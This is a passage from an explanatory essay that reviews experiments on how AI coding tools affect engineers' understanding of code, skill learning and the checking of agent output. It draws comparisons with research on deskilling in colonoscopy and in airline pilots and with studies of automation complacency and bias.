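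An LLM then wrote questions about each participant's new code, and Martin-Lopez and colleagues threw out the trivial or meaningless ones. The median score was 87.5% after working with AI and 100% after working without it. After adjusting for factors such as the task, experience and the amount of code, they found that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 11. Participants also switched between files far more often while answering if they had used AI (87 times on average, compared with 34), apparently to look up what they would otherwise have known.

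The loss of understanding varied a lot between tasks. Undergraduates lost almost nothing, perhaps because many of their tasks left little room for design choices. When master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch, those with AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those without it. AI also helped most with the work on this task. Only 12 students did it, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it makes sense that people learn less when they leave more of the thinking to AI.

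### Existing code

Engineers spend much of their time changing programs that others wrote. Two small experiments on such code found no clear effect of AI on understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to a sports website of 3,818 lines, one without GitHub Copilot and one with it. The students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the work in half the time with Copilot. On questions about the existing code, they scored 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

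Everyone worked without Copilot first. By the second round they already knew the website, so their scores should have gone up if Copilot had made no difference. Their scores didn't go up, perhaps because Copilot reduced what they learned, or because they were tired after an hour of programming and questions.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, gave 21 students the code for an online shop, which had more than 200 files. The students had to add customer registration, which meant changing at least five files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten could use only ordinary web pages. Afterwards, the students drew a diagram of how the relevant parts connect and answered multiple-choice questions. Their average scores were 59% with ChatGPT and 62% without it.

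| Experiment | What the questions were about | Score with more AI help | Score with less or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Faults in one's own method | 80% | 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Purpose of snippets in one's own program | 63% | 86% |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | One's own new code (medians) | 87.5% | 100% |
| Qiao and colleagues | An existing website | 48% | 52% |
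| Alakmeh and colleagues | An existing online shop | 59% | 62% |

The results differ less than they seem to, because all five scores were lower with more AI help and the last two experiments were too small to detect a moderate effect. In the online shop experiment, the students' scores varied so much that a true gap of 15 percentage points in either direction would fit the data.

There is also good reason to expect a smaller gap with existing code. Writing a method by hand helps a person understand it, and someone who generates it loses part of that advantage. In the last two experiments, nobody had written the website or the shop, so everyone had to learn the code by reading it. The gap may also have been smaller because only four of the ten people without AI finished the registration task, and people who run out of time may never reach some of the code covered by the questions.

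Averages can also hide differences in how people work. Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their participants by how much they relied on AI to understand the system, plan the change and carry it out. Eight were "AI-steered" (they let the tool lead) and scored 36%, about half the others' score. Four of the five in this group who had ChatGPT completed the registration task. All eight failed a second task, letting customers log in, for which nobody could use outside help.

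The differences between the groups don't establish that letting AI lead destroys understanding. The researchers used participants' diagrams both to sort them into groups and to score their comprehension, so some of the gap results from the method. Three of the eight also had no access to ChatGPT in the first task, so their low scores can't be an effect of using it that day. The scores may still reflect years of relying on it, or little experience with this kind of program.

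Qiao and colleagues tracked minute by minute how 15 students worked with Copilot. The eight who understood the website best switched from writing code to inspecting it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The weaker group spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 8% for the stronger group. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier experiment with ten students, similarly found that low performers spent more of their code-writing time pasting from Copilot's chat. Good programmers may check more because they already understand more, so finding out whether checking itself helps would take an experiment that assigns some people to check and others not to.

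### Can engineers tell what they don't understand?

Poor understanding would do less damage if engineers noticed it, because they could then reread the code or ask for help, and some evidence suggests that they do notice. Before the fault search, Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of each method they had produced from 1 to 5. Each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per fault. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, students who rated their understanding higher also tended to score higher. Agent users knew that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. The AI-steered students in the online shop experiment rated their confidence in making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5, the lowest of any group.

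But the ratings are a poor guide to how well someone understands a particular piece of code. Of the 33 participants whose ratings Oertel and colleagues could use, 18 gave their generated and hand-written methods the same rating. Seventeen gave the generated method the highest rating, although participants on average missed a fifth of the faults in such code. When asked about generated code in general, everyone agreed that they understood it less well than their own. One participant found the unseen code, which an LLM had also written, easier to follow than the generated code and took this as a sign that human code is easier to read.

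A rating also covers a whole method or program, so someone who gives a 4 knows that something is missing but not which line they have misread. They would have to reread all of it to find that line.

People seem to be worse at judging how much time AI saves them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it.

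The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). In it, developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include a small slowdown. METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the experiment and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI for, so the true speed-up was probably larger. Balepur and colleagues also note this selection bias.

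The update doesn't show that developers have become better judges of their own speed. METR measured time, not understanding, but the two judgements are connected because an engineer deciding whether to write a method by hand has to weigh the time saved by using AI against the understanding lost. The developers in the first trial would have counted lost time as saved time. They may have misjudged their speed because people never do the same task twice under the same conditions, so they have nothing to compare their time with. They get at least some feedback on their understanding when they try to read the code and get stuck.

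That feedback works only for code they try to read. People in these experiments rated a method they had just produced or a program whose features they had been building for an hour, and they could not have rated a part they didn't know existed.

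## Do engineers lose, or never gain, the skill to judge a design?

The lamp shop already has the newcomer, who doesn't yet know its system, and the veteran, whose design skills have faded. Suppose it also hires a graduate who has never designed anything without an agent, and so never gained the skills the veteran has lost.

All three might give the same poor answer when asked whether the price-drop emails should go out every night or as soon as a price falls, so a single test can't tell them apart. To show that the veteran has lost skill, researchers would need to know how well the veteran designed three years ago, and few employers measure that. Learning is easier to study because researchers can teach something new to two groups, one with AI and one without, and compare them.

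### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 developers and Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow. The lamp shop might use it to keep serving customers while it waits for the mail company to reply. All the developers had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

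The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution to both tasks. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading Trio code and finding errors in it.

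According to Anthropic, the average score was 50% with AI and 67% without it. Both Anthropic and the paper call this a 17% difference, meaning 17 percentage points. The AI users' average was roughly a quarter lower than that of the people without AI. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the two averages were probably a little closer than 50% and 67%.

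AI users gained little time in return, finishing about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. But AI did help people finish. Four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with it did.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so a second experiment is needed to confirm it, but they plausibly attribute the pattern to the errors developers met during the tasks. The median developer without AI ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into one. A common mistake with Trio is to leave out the word "await" when calling a function. Python then prepares the job but never runs it, and prints a warning. Working out what the warning means teaches a developer how Trio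 schedules its work, which a developer whose code runs the first time has no reason to find out.

Unlike the forewarned participants in the pattern-copying experiment, the AI users did worse even though they knew a quiz was coming. Shen and Tamkin told all the developers to work as fast as possible and paid them the same flat fee, so they had little reason to slow down and learn. Engineers with a deadline are often in a similar position.

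### Six ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they had worked.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
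| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The table is weak evidence for letting AI write the code and then asking it to explain, because the 86% is the average of two people, one of whom may already have been good at this sort of programming. Participants also chose their own way of working. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, as we'd expect if they had been struggling from the start. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that the style of use caused the scores.

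Still, the differences are large. The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, while the twelve who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged about 33%. People who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, so any benefit of doing the work oneself probably comes from thinking rather than typing.

Only 16 of the 25 AI users with a usable recording asked the assistant for code. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect a bigger loss with coding agents, which write code by default and leave people fewer questions to compose. GPT-4o was already old when the paper came out, and an agent from late 2026 could finish both tasks unaided, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much time AI saves today. The finding on learning is less affected, unless newer tools also explain their work better or people spend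 the time they save studying that work.

A more serious limitation is that the whole session, including the quiz, took about an hour. Shen and Tamkin point out that skills form over months or years. The people without AI may have lost most of their advantage by the following week, or the AI users may have caught up the next time they needed Trio. The experiment also had no group helped by a human colleague, who might have given away the answers just as freely.

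The quiz is only indirect evidence of whether engineers can judge a design. Nobody had to choose between Trio and another library, or decide whether the program needed asynchronous code. The questions about concepts come closest to testing this skill, because an engineer needs those concepts to judge whether an agent has used the library sensibly.

### Engineers over months

Few studies follow working engineers long enough to see their skills change. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) describes such evidence on professionals as largely missing. Some field experiments have followed developers for months, but they counted completed tasks and did not test what the developers could do without AI.

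Vella and Blincoe surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. By the second survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code because of AI, and their work had shifted modestly from creating things toward checking them. The share who named maintainability as their main concern about AI tools rose from 3% to 19%, which might mean they had begun to find some code hard to change. These results are all self-reported, and Vella and Blincoe have not yet published the answers to their questions about skill development. The developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so engineers' own estimates of how much skill they have lost may also be unreliable.

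Junior engineers have the most learning to lose, because more of their work is new to them. They may also get less of that work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research on AI-generated code, argues that companies that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. Its evidence includes a fall of more than 75% in enrolment at Epicodus, a coding school, in the year to January 2024. But Epicodus did not publicly blame AI, and the fall came before coding agents were in wide use. The argument also assumes that companies will still need seniors to check AI's work in ten years, which nobody knows. If they do, companies will need to give juniors work they can learn from, as well as hire them.

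### Doctors who look for growths

Medicine has better evidence on losing a skill, because hospitals record how well doctors perform. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

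*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4% on AI-free days in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5.

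If the tool caused this, very experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. But at the same time, Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which can happen by chance when a normal period follows an unusually good one.

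Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the tool switched on. If the tool helps and the only change was that doctors got worse without it, we might expect this figure to be at least the original 28.4%. The shortfall could be due to chance, but a change in patients or workload would explain both declines.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

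| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but almost none of that gain remained without it once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They had neither lost skill nor clearly learned anything from the tool. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, likewise found no decline in detection during examinations without AI.

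Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the tool had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor who expects help tomorrow may search less actively today, then resume searching actively once the help stops. If that's right, the Polish doctors relaxed their attention without losing any skill. The same could be true of an engineer who designs something by hand after a month of using agents.

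Some evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better without it than doctors trained conventionally, though the study compared only six doctors. A tool that points out a growth while a trainee is looking for it gives immediate feedback. A coding agent that delivers a finished wish-list feature does the searching itself, which is closer to giving the trainee a written list of growths.

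This research gives weak support to the idea that AI quickly erodes an expert's skill. It also concerns a narrow skill, spotting something on a screen, and the doctors still carried out every examination themselves, whereas an engineer who delegates a design may not look at the alternatives at all. Hospitals can count the adenomas doctors find, but no one has an equivalent count for good design decisions, so engineers' skill could decline for years before anybody measured it.

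### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, and some of the tasks it does for them are closer to design work than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. They averaged about 17,800 hours of flying experience.

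The pilots could still fly the plane by hand. With the autopilot off, they followed their course almost perfectly on arrival, although they strayed from their assigned speed and altitude somewhat more often. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance off, so this skill seems to survive years of little use.

The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight in their heads. Normally a computer stores the route and moves the plane from one point to the next. Without the computer, all but one could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to the station. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. According to Casner and colleagues, they remembered how to operate the equipment but failed to check where they were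 and work out what had to happen next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter, which shows height, began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. But 12 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and five never compared it with the other altimeters. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed down or climbed until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

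Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off the stall warning more often. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow along while the automation works. This is only a correlation, and pilots with weaker skills may also find it harder to concentrate. More importantly, the study tested each pilot only once. Without a test from before they relied on automation, we can't tell how much these pilots had declined or whether they had ever been good at diagnosing a failed altimeter.

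Casner and colleagues cite an older experiment that fills part of this gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. The experiment measured a real loss, but from not flying at all rather than from flying with automation.

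Typing code is loosely like handling the controls, and judging a design is like keeping track of the flight, which suggests that design judgment would fade faster than the ability to type code. I would not push the parallel far, because a pilot's navigation has a correct answer on a chart and design often has no such answer. Finding a fault in an unfamiliar system is a closer match, and both the pilots and Shen and Tamkin's AI users had trouble doing it.

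### Is architectural judgement safer than programming skill?

It is reasonable to think that engineers keep the skill to judge a design, because people lose skills they stop using, and engineers seem to have handed over much more coding than design. In Vella and Blincoe's second survey, respondents rated the change in their time spent designing at 2.89 on a scale where 3 means "about the same", compared with 1.92 for writing code. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions found that people still made most of the planning decisions. Engineers who forget some syntax but still compare architectures may have lost little that matters. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect remembering syntax to become less important than designing systems.

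A study of pilots gives this view a little support. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a US government-archived report completed in 2024, compared eight current airline pilots with two groups of eight who had not flown for six months to two years. Planning and prediction seemed to hold up better than collecting information, combining it and making estimates. The groups were very small, and the pilots who were not current had stopped flying altogether. Engineers who use agents are still working, so they may lose less skill, or lose different skills.

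However, engineers who spend as much time on design as before may be practising a different skill. An engineer might once have spent an hour comparing two designs, such as a program that runs every night and emails sent at each price change, but could now spend that hour reading one long plan from an agent. A survey would count both as design, but only the comparison requires the engineer to think of an alternative.

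Judgement about design also draws on programming experience. A veteran who has had to apologise for duplicate emails will ask what happens when the email provider is down. A graduate can learn that question from a colleague or an LLM, but there are thousands like it, and engineers have usually learned them by building things that went wrong. If they still need that experience, a decline in programming practice would eventually weaken architectural judgement too.

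This delay would affect the veteran and the graduate differently. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on aircraft handling depends on pilots having first mastered the skill, and may not hold if training changes. The veteran at the lamp shop learned to design before agents existed and may keep most of that judgement for years. The graduate has no comparable judgement to keep, so a company that looks only at its senior staff could conclude that there is no problem.

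## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

The veteran at the lamp shop may still be able to tell a good design from a bad one, but that only helps if the veteran looks closely at what the agent has built. Suppose the agent has delivered forty sound pull requests in a row, and the forty-first sends customers' addresses to a new mail company. Engineers have supervised agents like this for only a few years, but pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have supervised automation that usually works for decades, and psychologists have studied how well they do it.

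### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. By then something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions. But the operator no longer does the everyday work that kept those skills fresh.

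Knowledge also fades without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. They need to know the plant's current state as well. According to Bainbridge, people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to step in may not have time for that. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

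Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

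An engineer at the lamp shop who leaves the easy features to agents still has to fix the double charge that no agent could, in code the engineer has never worked on. Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. The shop's nightly program could do this because it retries whenever the mail company is down. The emails still go out, so people might not notice if the mail company is failing more often every week.

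In other ways engineers are better off than plant operators. An operator may have seconds to react, but an engineer can leave a pull request until tomorrow, run the code, ask a colleague about it, or often undo the change after it has gone live. Bainbridge accepted that automatic shutdown is the straightforward answer where shutting down is simple and cheap. The half-hour limit on attention therefore has little bearing on code review. The argument about knowledge applies better, although engineers who realise they are missing something can usually take an afternoon to learn it.

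Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, and two of its examples show operators who were reluctant to leave the work to the automation. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. In a study by Ephrath, the system performed worse when a computer helped, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

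### Complacency in a flight simulator

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliance on automation makes people miss its failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed one, which they were supposed to catch.

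For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, that share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was.

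The participants could therefore see the failures, and missed them only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Some of the people with a constant system had one that was always poor, so the effect may not depend only on a good record. People may have less reason to recheck a system that always behaves the same way.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes complacency more to how people divide limited attention than to a flaw of character. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it toward the manual tasks and away from the one the automation seems to be handling. The review found this in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. An engineer who repairs a search page while an AI agent builds a wish list is dividing attention in the same way.

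Engineers would not necessarily check more carefully if they had nothing else to do. UC Santa Barbara describes an experiment in which Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler had pilots monitor a flight. The pilots missed 25% of the altitude crossings they were supposed to watch for. They missed some events because other tasks interrupted them, but when nothing interrupted them their minds wandered, and they said they were thinking about something unrelated up to half the time. Monitoring is also tiring. Grier (2003) describes studies in which people on long watches became restless, sleepy and fatigued, and developed headaches.

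### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Someone watching several things can't look at all of them at once, and will miss some faults even on the best possible schedule. Suppose a warning light stays on for 10 seconds, and the operator's other duties make it best to look at it every 20 seconds. An operator who keeps to this schedule will miss about half the warnings. To call the operator complacent, we would have to know the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often.

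Operators may not always be to blame when they stop checking. In a 2000 paper quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, Moray and Inagaki warn that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". For example, if a warning light should stay on until somebody responds but doesn't, telling operators to try harder won't fix the problem.

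*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to work out how often people should check the automated task in a flight simulation. In the model, the best schedule didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

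Engineers face the same trade-off. Checking AI's work takes time, and *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which checking took up 22.4% of the session. Suppose a careful review of a pull request takes 30 minutes and one pull request in 100 contains a serious hidden fault. If the fault would take 20 hours to fix, a review that always catches it saves 12 minutes on average, which is less than the 30 minutes it takes. If the fault would take 100 hours to fix, the review saves an hour on average and is well worth doing.

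By this calculation, an engineer who skims small changes from a reliable agent may be acting sensibly. But engineers seldom know how often an agent's work contains a serious fault, and a new version of the agent can suddenly change that rate. The calculation also treats catching faults as the only benefit of checking. An engineer who skips forty pull requests doesn't learn how the shop's system has changed, even if all forty were sound. I think Moray's objection to the word "complacent" is right, but engineers who skip the checks still lose that understanding.

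### Bad advice and missing advice

Complacency research grew out of studies of monitoring, where the automation is supposed to raise an alarm. When a tool gives advice, psychologists speak of automation bias. They distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. If an AI reviewer suggests deleting the copy of the price saved in every lamp shop order, an engineer who agrees will make the old invoices wrong.

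People make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Unlike bad advice, a missing warning gives the engineer no statement to question. If the AI reviewer doesn't mention that customers' addresses now go to another company, the engineer may assume nothing is wrong.

Recent experiments have mostly tested commission errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI tool's estimate. The tool improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct judgements for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the tool less.

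The 7% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of the tool's influence, because people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice, and the experts never repeated the task without AI.

People also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on a task where an AI system sometimes contradicted their first answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of cases, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A safeguard that only makes people more suspicious could therefore make their decisions worse.

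The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on advanced AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), one of its main pieces of evidence, describes an experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers looked at tables from company reports and checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually written these suggestions themselves to control the errors.

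Half of the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the others could mark it as wrong without correcting it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more errors through, according to the safety report. However, they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, versus 66% for the others). The extra work made them more likely to accept any suggestion, which is harmful only when the suggestion is wrong.

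Beck and colleagues found that people with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through. They had measured these views a week earlier in a separate survey, which only 1,230 of the participants took. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference to how people treated the rest, and neither did a 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth.

The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Someone reviewing an agent's code may similarly spot a wrong variable name but miss a sensible-looking price history that breaks the shop's rule on deleting old data.

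The experiment is weaker evidence about automation that usually works, because four of the seven suggestions that counted toward the results were wrong. Three good suggestions are also a much shorter record than forty good pull requests.

### Do experts check better?

The workers in that experiment had no stake in the emissions figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the studies that found it had paid online workers to do tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work.

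Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to review the advice properly. The bonus in the emissions experiment didn't work, which counts slightly against this, but 75 pence is a much weaker incentive than having to face an angry customer. Experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of motivation. The comparison also rests on few studies, most of them about medical or similar decisions, and none of the experts had watched one tool succeed for months.

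This is still good news for engineers, who are usually experts with a stake in the result. The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts too, but much of that research concerned people with several tasks competing for their attention. An engineer who knows payments well is probably fairly safe when reviewing one change to the checkout, but is closer to the people in the flight simulator when reviewing a change to an unfamiliar part of the system between two meetings.

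### Early evidence from programmers

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Engineers decide whether to check their work partly by how confident they feel, so this false confidence makes the insecure code more likely to go unchecked.

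The result is now mainly of historical interest because coding tools have changed so much since 2022. Even for early tools, the size of the problem was uncertain. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) compares the result with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs.

Agents give people more to check and less to do while the agent works. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers, one at a time, use an agent called Cline. The engineers had between less than one year and more than ten years of experience. Each gave Cline the same prewritten request for a script that finds an Excel file with a sheet named "dashboard" in a folder and copies data from it into a new file.

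All four participants worked hard at first to understand the request, and three read the agent's plan carefully. While the agent wrote and ran the code, two looked around the room. At the end they mostly checked whether the Excel file was right, and they looked further only when they found an error in it. Catalan and colleagues describe this as choosing the easiest check that confirms the task is finished.

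Afterwards, without access to the code, none of the four participants could say how many functions the script contained, and two could explain what the first one did. The number of functions is trivial, and it is reasonable to look away while a machine works. The script also solved a problem that none of them had, so they had little reason to remember it. It is more concerning that two could not explain the first function, but a study of four people doing one short task can only show that this happens.

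### What brain recordings add

Watching an engineer look away doesn't show how hard the engineer is thinking. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, tried to measure this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Eleven students with development experience each did two 20-minute sessions, one with a chat assistant (GitHub Copilot Chat) and one with an agent (Cursor). In one session they added features to their own project, and in the other they added a form to an unfamiliar web application.

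The researchers used two measures. One compares alpha waves on the two sides of the forehead. This slow rhythm weakens where the brain is more active, so stronger alpha on the right means the left side is more active. Psychologists associate that pattern with being drawn toward an activity, while the reverse suggests an urge to withdraw from it. The score is the natural logarithm of alpha power on the right minus the natural logarithm of alpha power on the left, so zero means the sides are equal.

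The median score was 0.38 when students used the chat assistant on their own projects, so alpha power was about 1.5 times as strong on the right as on the left. With the agent, the median was close to zero, at -0.04 on their own projects and 0.17 on the unfamiliar application. Schutz and colleagues interpret this as indifference to the outcome, and suggest that people lose interest in results that don't depend on their own choices.

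The other measure estimates mental effort. It is the power of theta waves, an even slower rhythm, at the front of the head divided by the power of alpha waves further back. This ratio tends to rise when people hold more in mind. The researchers compared it with each student's ratio at rest.

| Code the students worked on | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Their own project | 2.0 times resting level (6 students) | 2.6 times resting level (3 students) |
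| An unfamiliar application | 1.3 times resting level (5 students) | 1.6 times resting level (6 students) |

Students put in more mental effort with the agent on both kinds of code, most of all while they wrote prompts and looked at the running program. If that's right, handing work to an agent doesn't save mental effort, and people do the remaining work with less interest. This would fit the older finding that monitoring is tiring.

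The table is much weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody used both tools on the same kind of code, so each row compares different people. The six students who used the chat assistant on their own projects used the agent on the unfamiliar application, and their figure was lower with the agent (1.6) than with the assistant (2.0). The study attributes this to the change of project, which is plausible but hard to confirm with so few people. The highest figure in the table comes from three students, because the headset recorded no usable signal in two of the five sessions.

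Schutz and colleagues recorded almost 8,000 two-second stretches of EEG, but from only eleven students, and more measurements of the same student don't show how other students would respond. The headset was also noisier than laboratory equipment, and the study had no session without AI for comparison. The researchers call the study exploratory and describe the EEG results without testing them statistically. Professionals who have to maintain what they build might show a different pattern, and so might these students after a month with the agent.

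The students who used the agent on the unfamiliar application also reported trusting AI more than the others did, though their work was not significantly better. They rated their trust in AI in general after using both tools, so we can't tell which session it came from.

### From reading code to running the program

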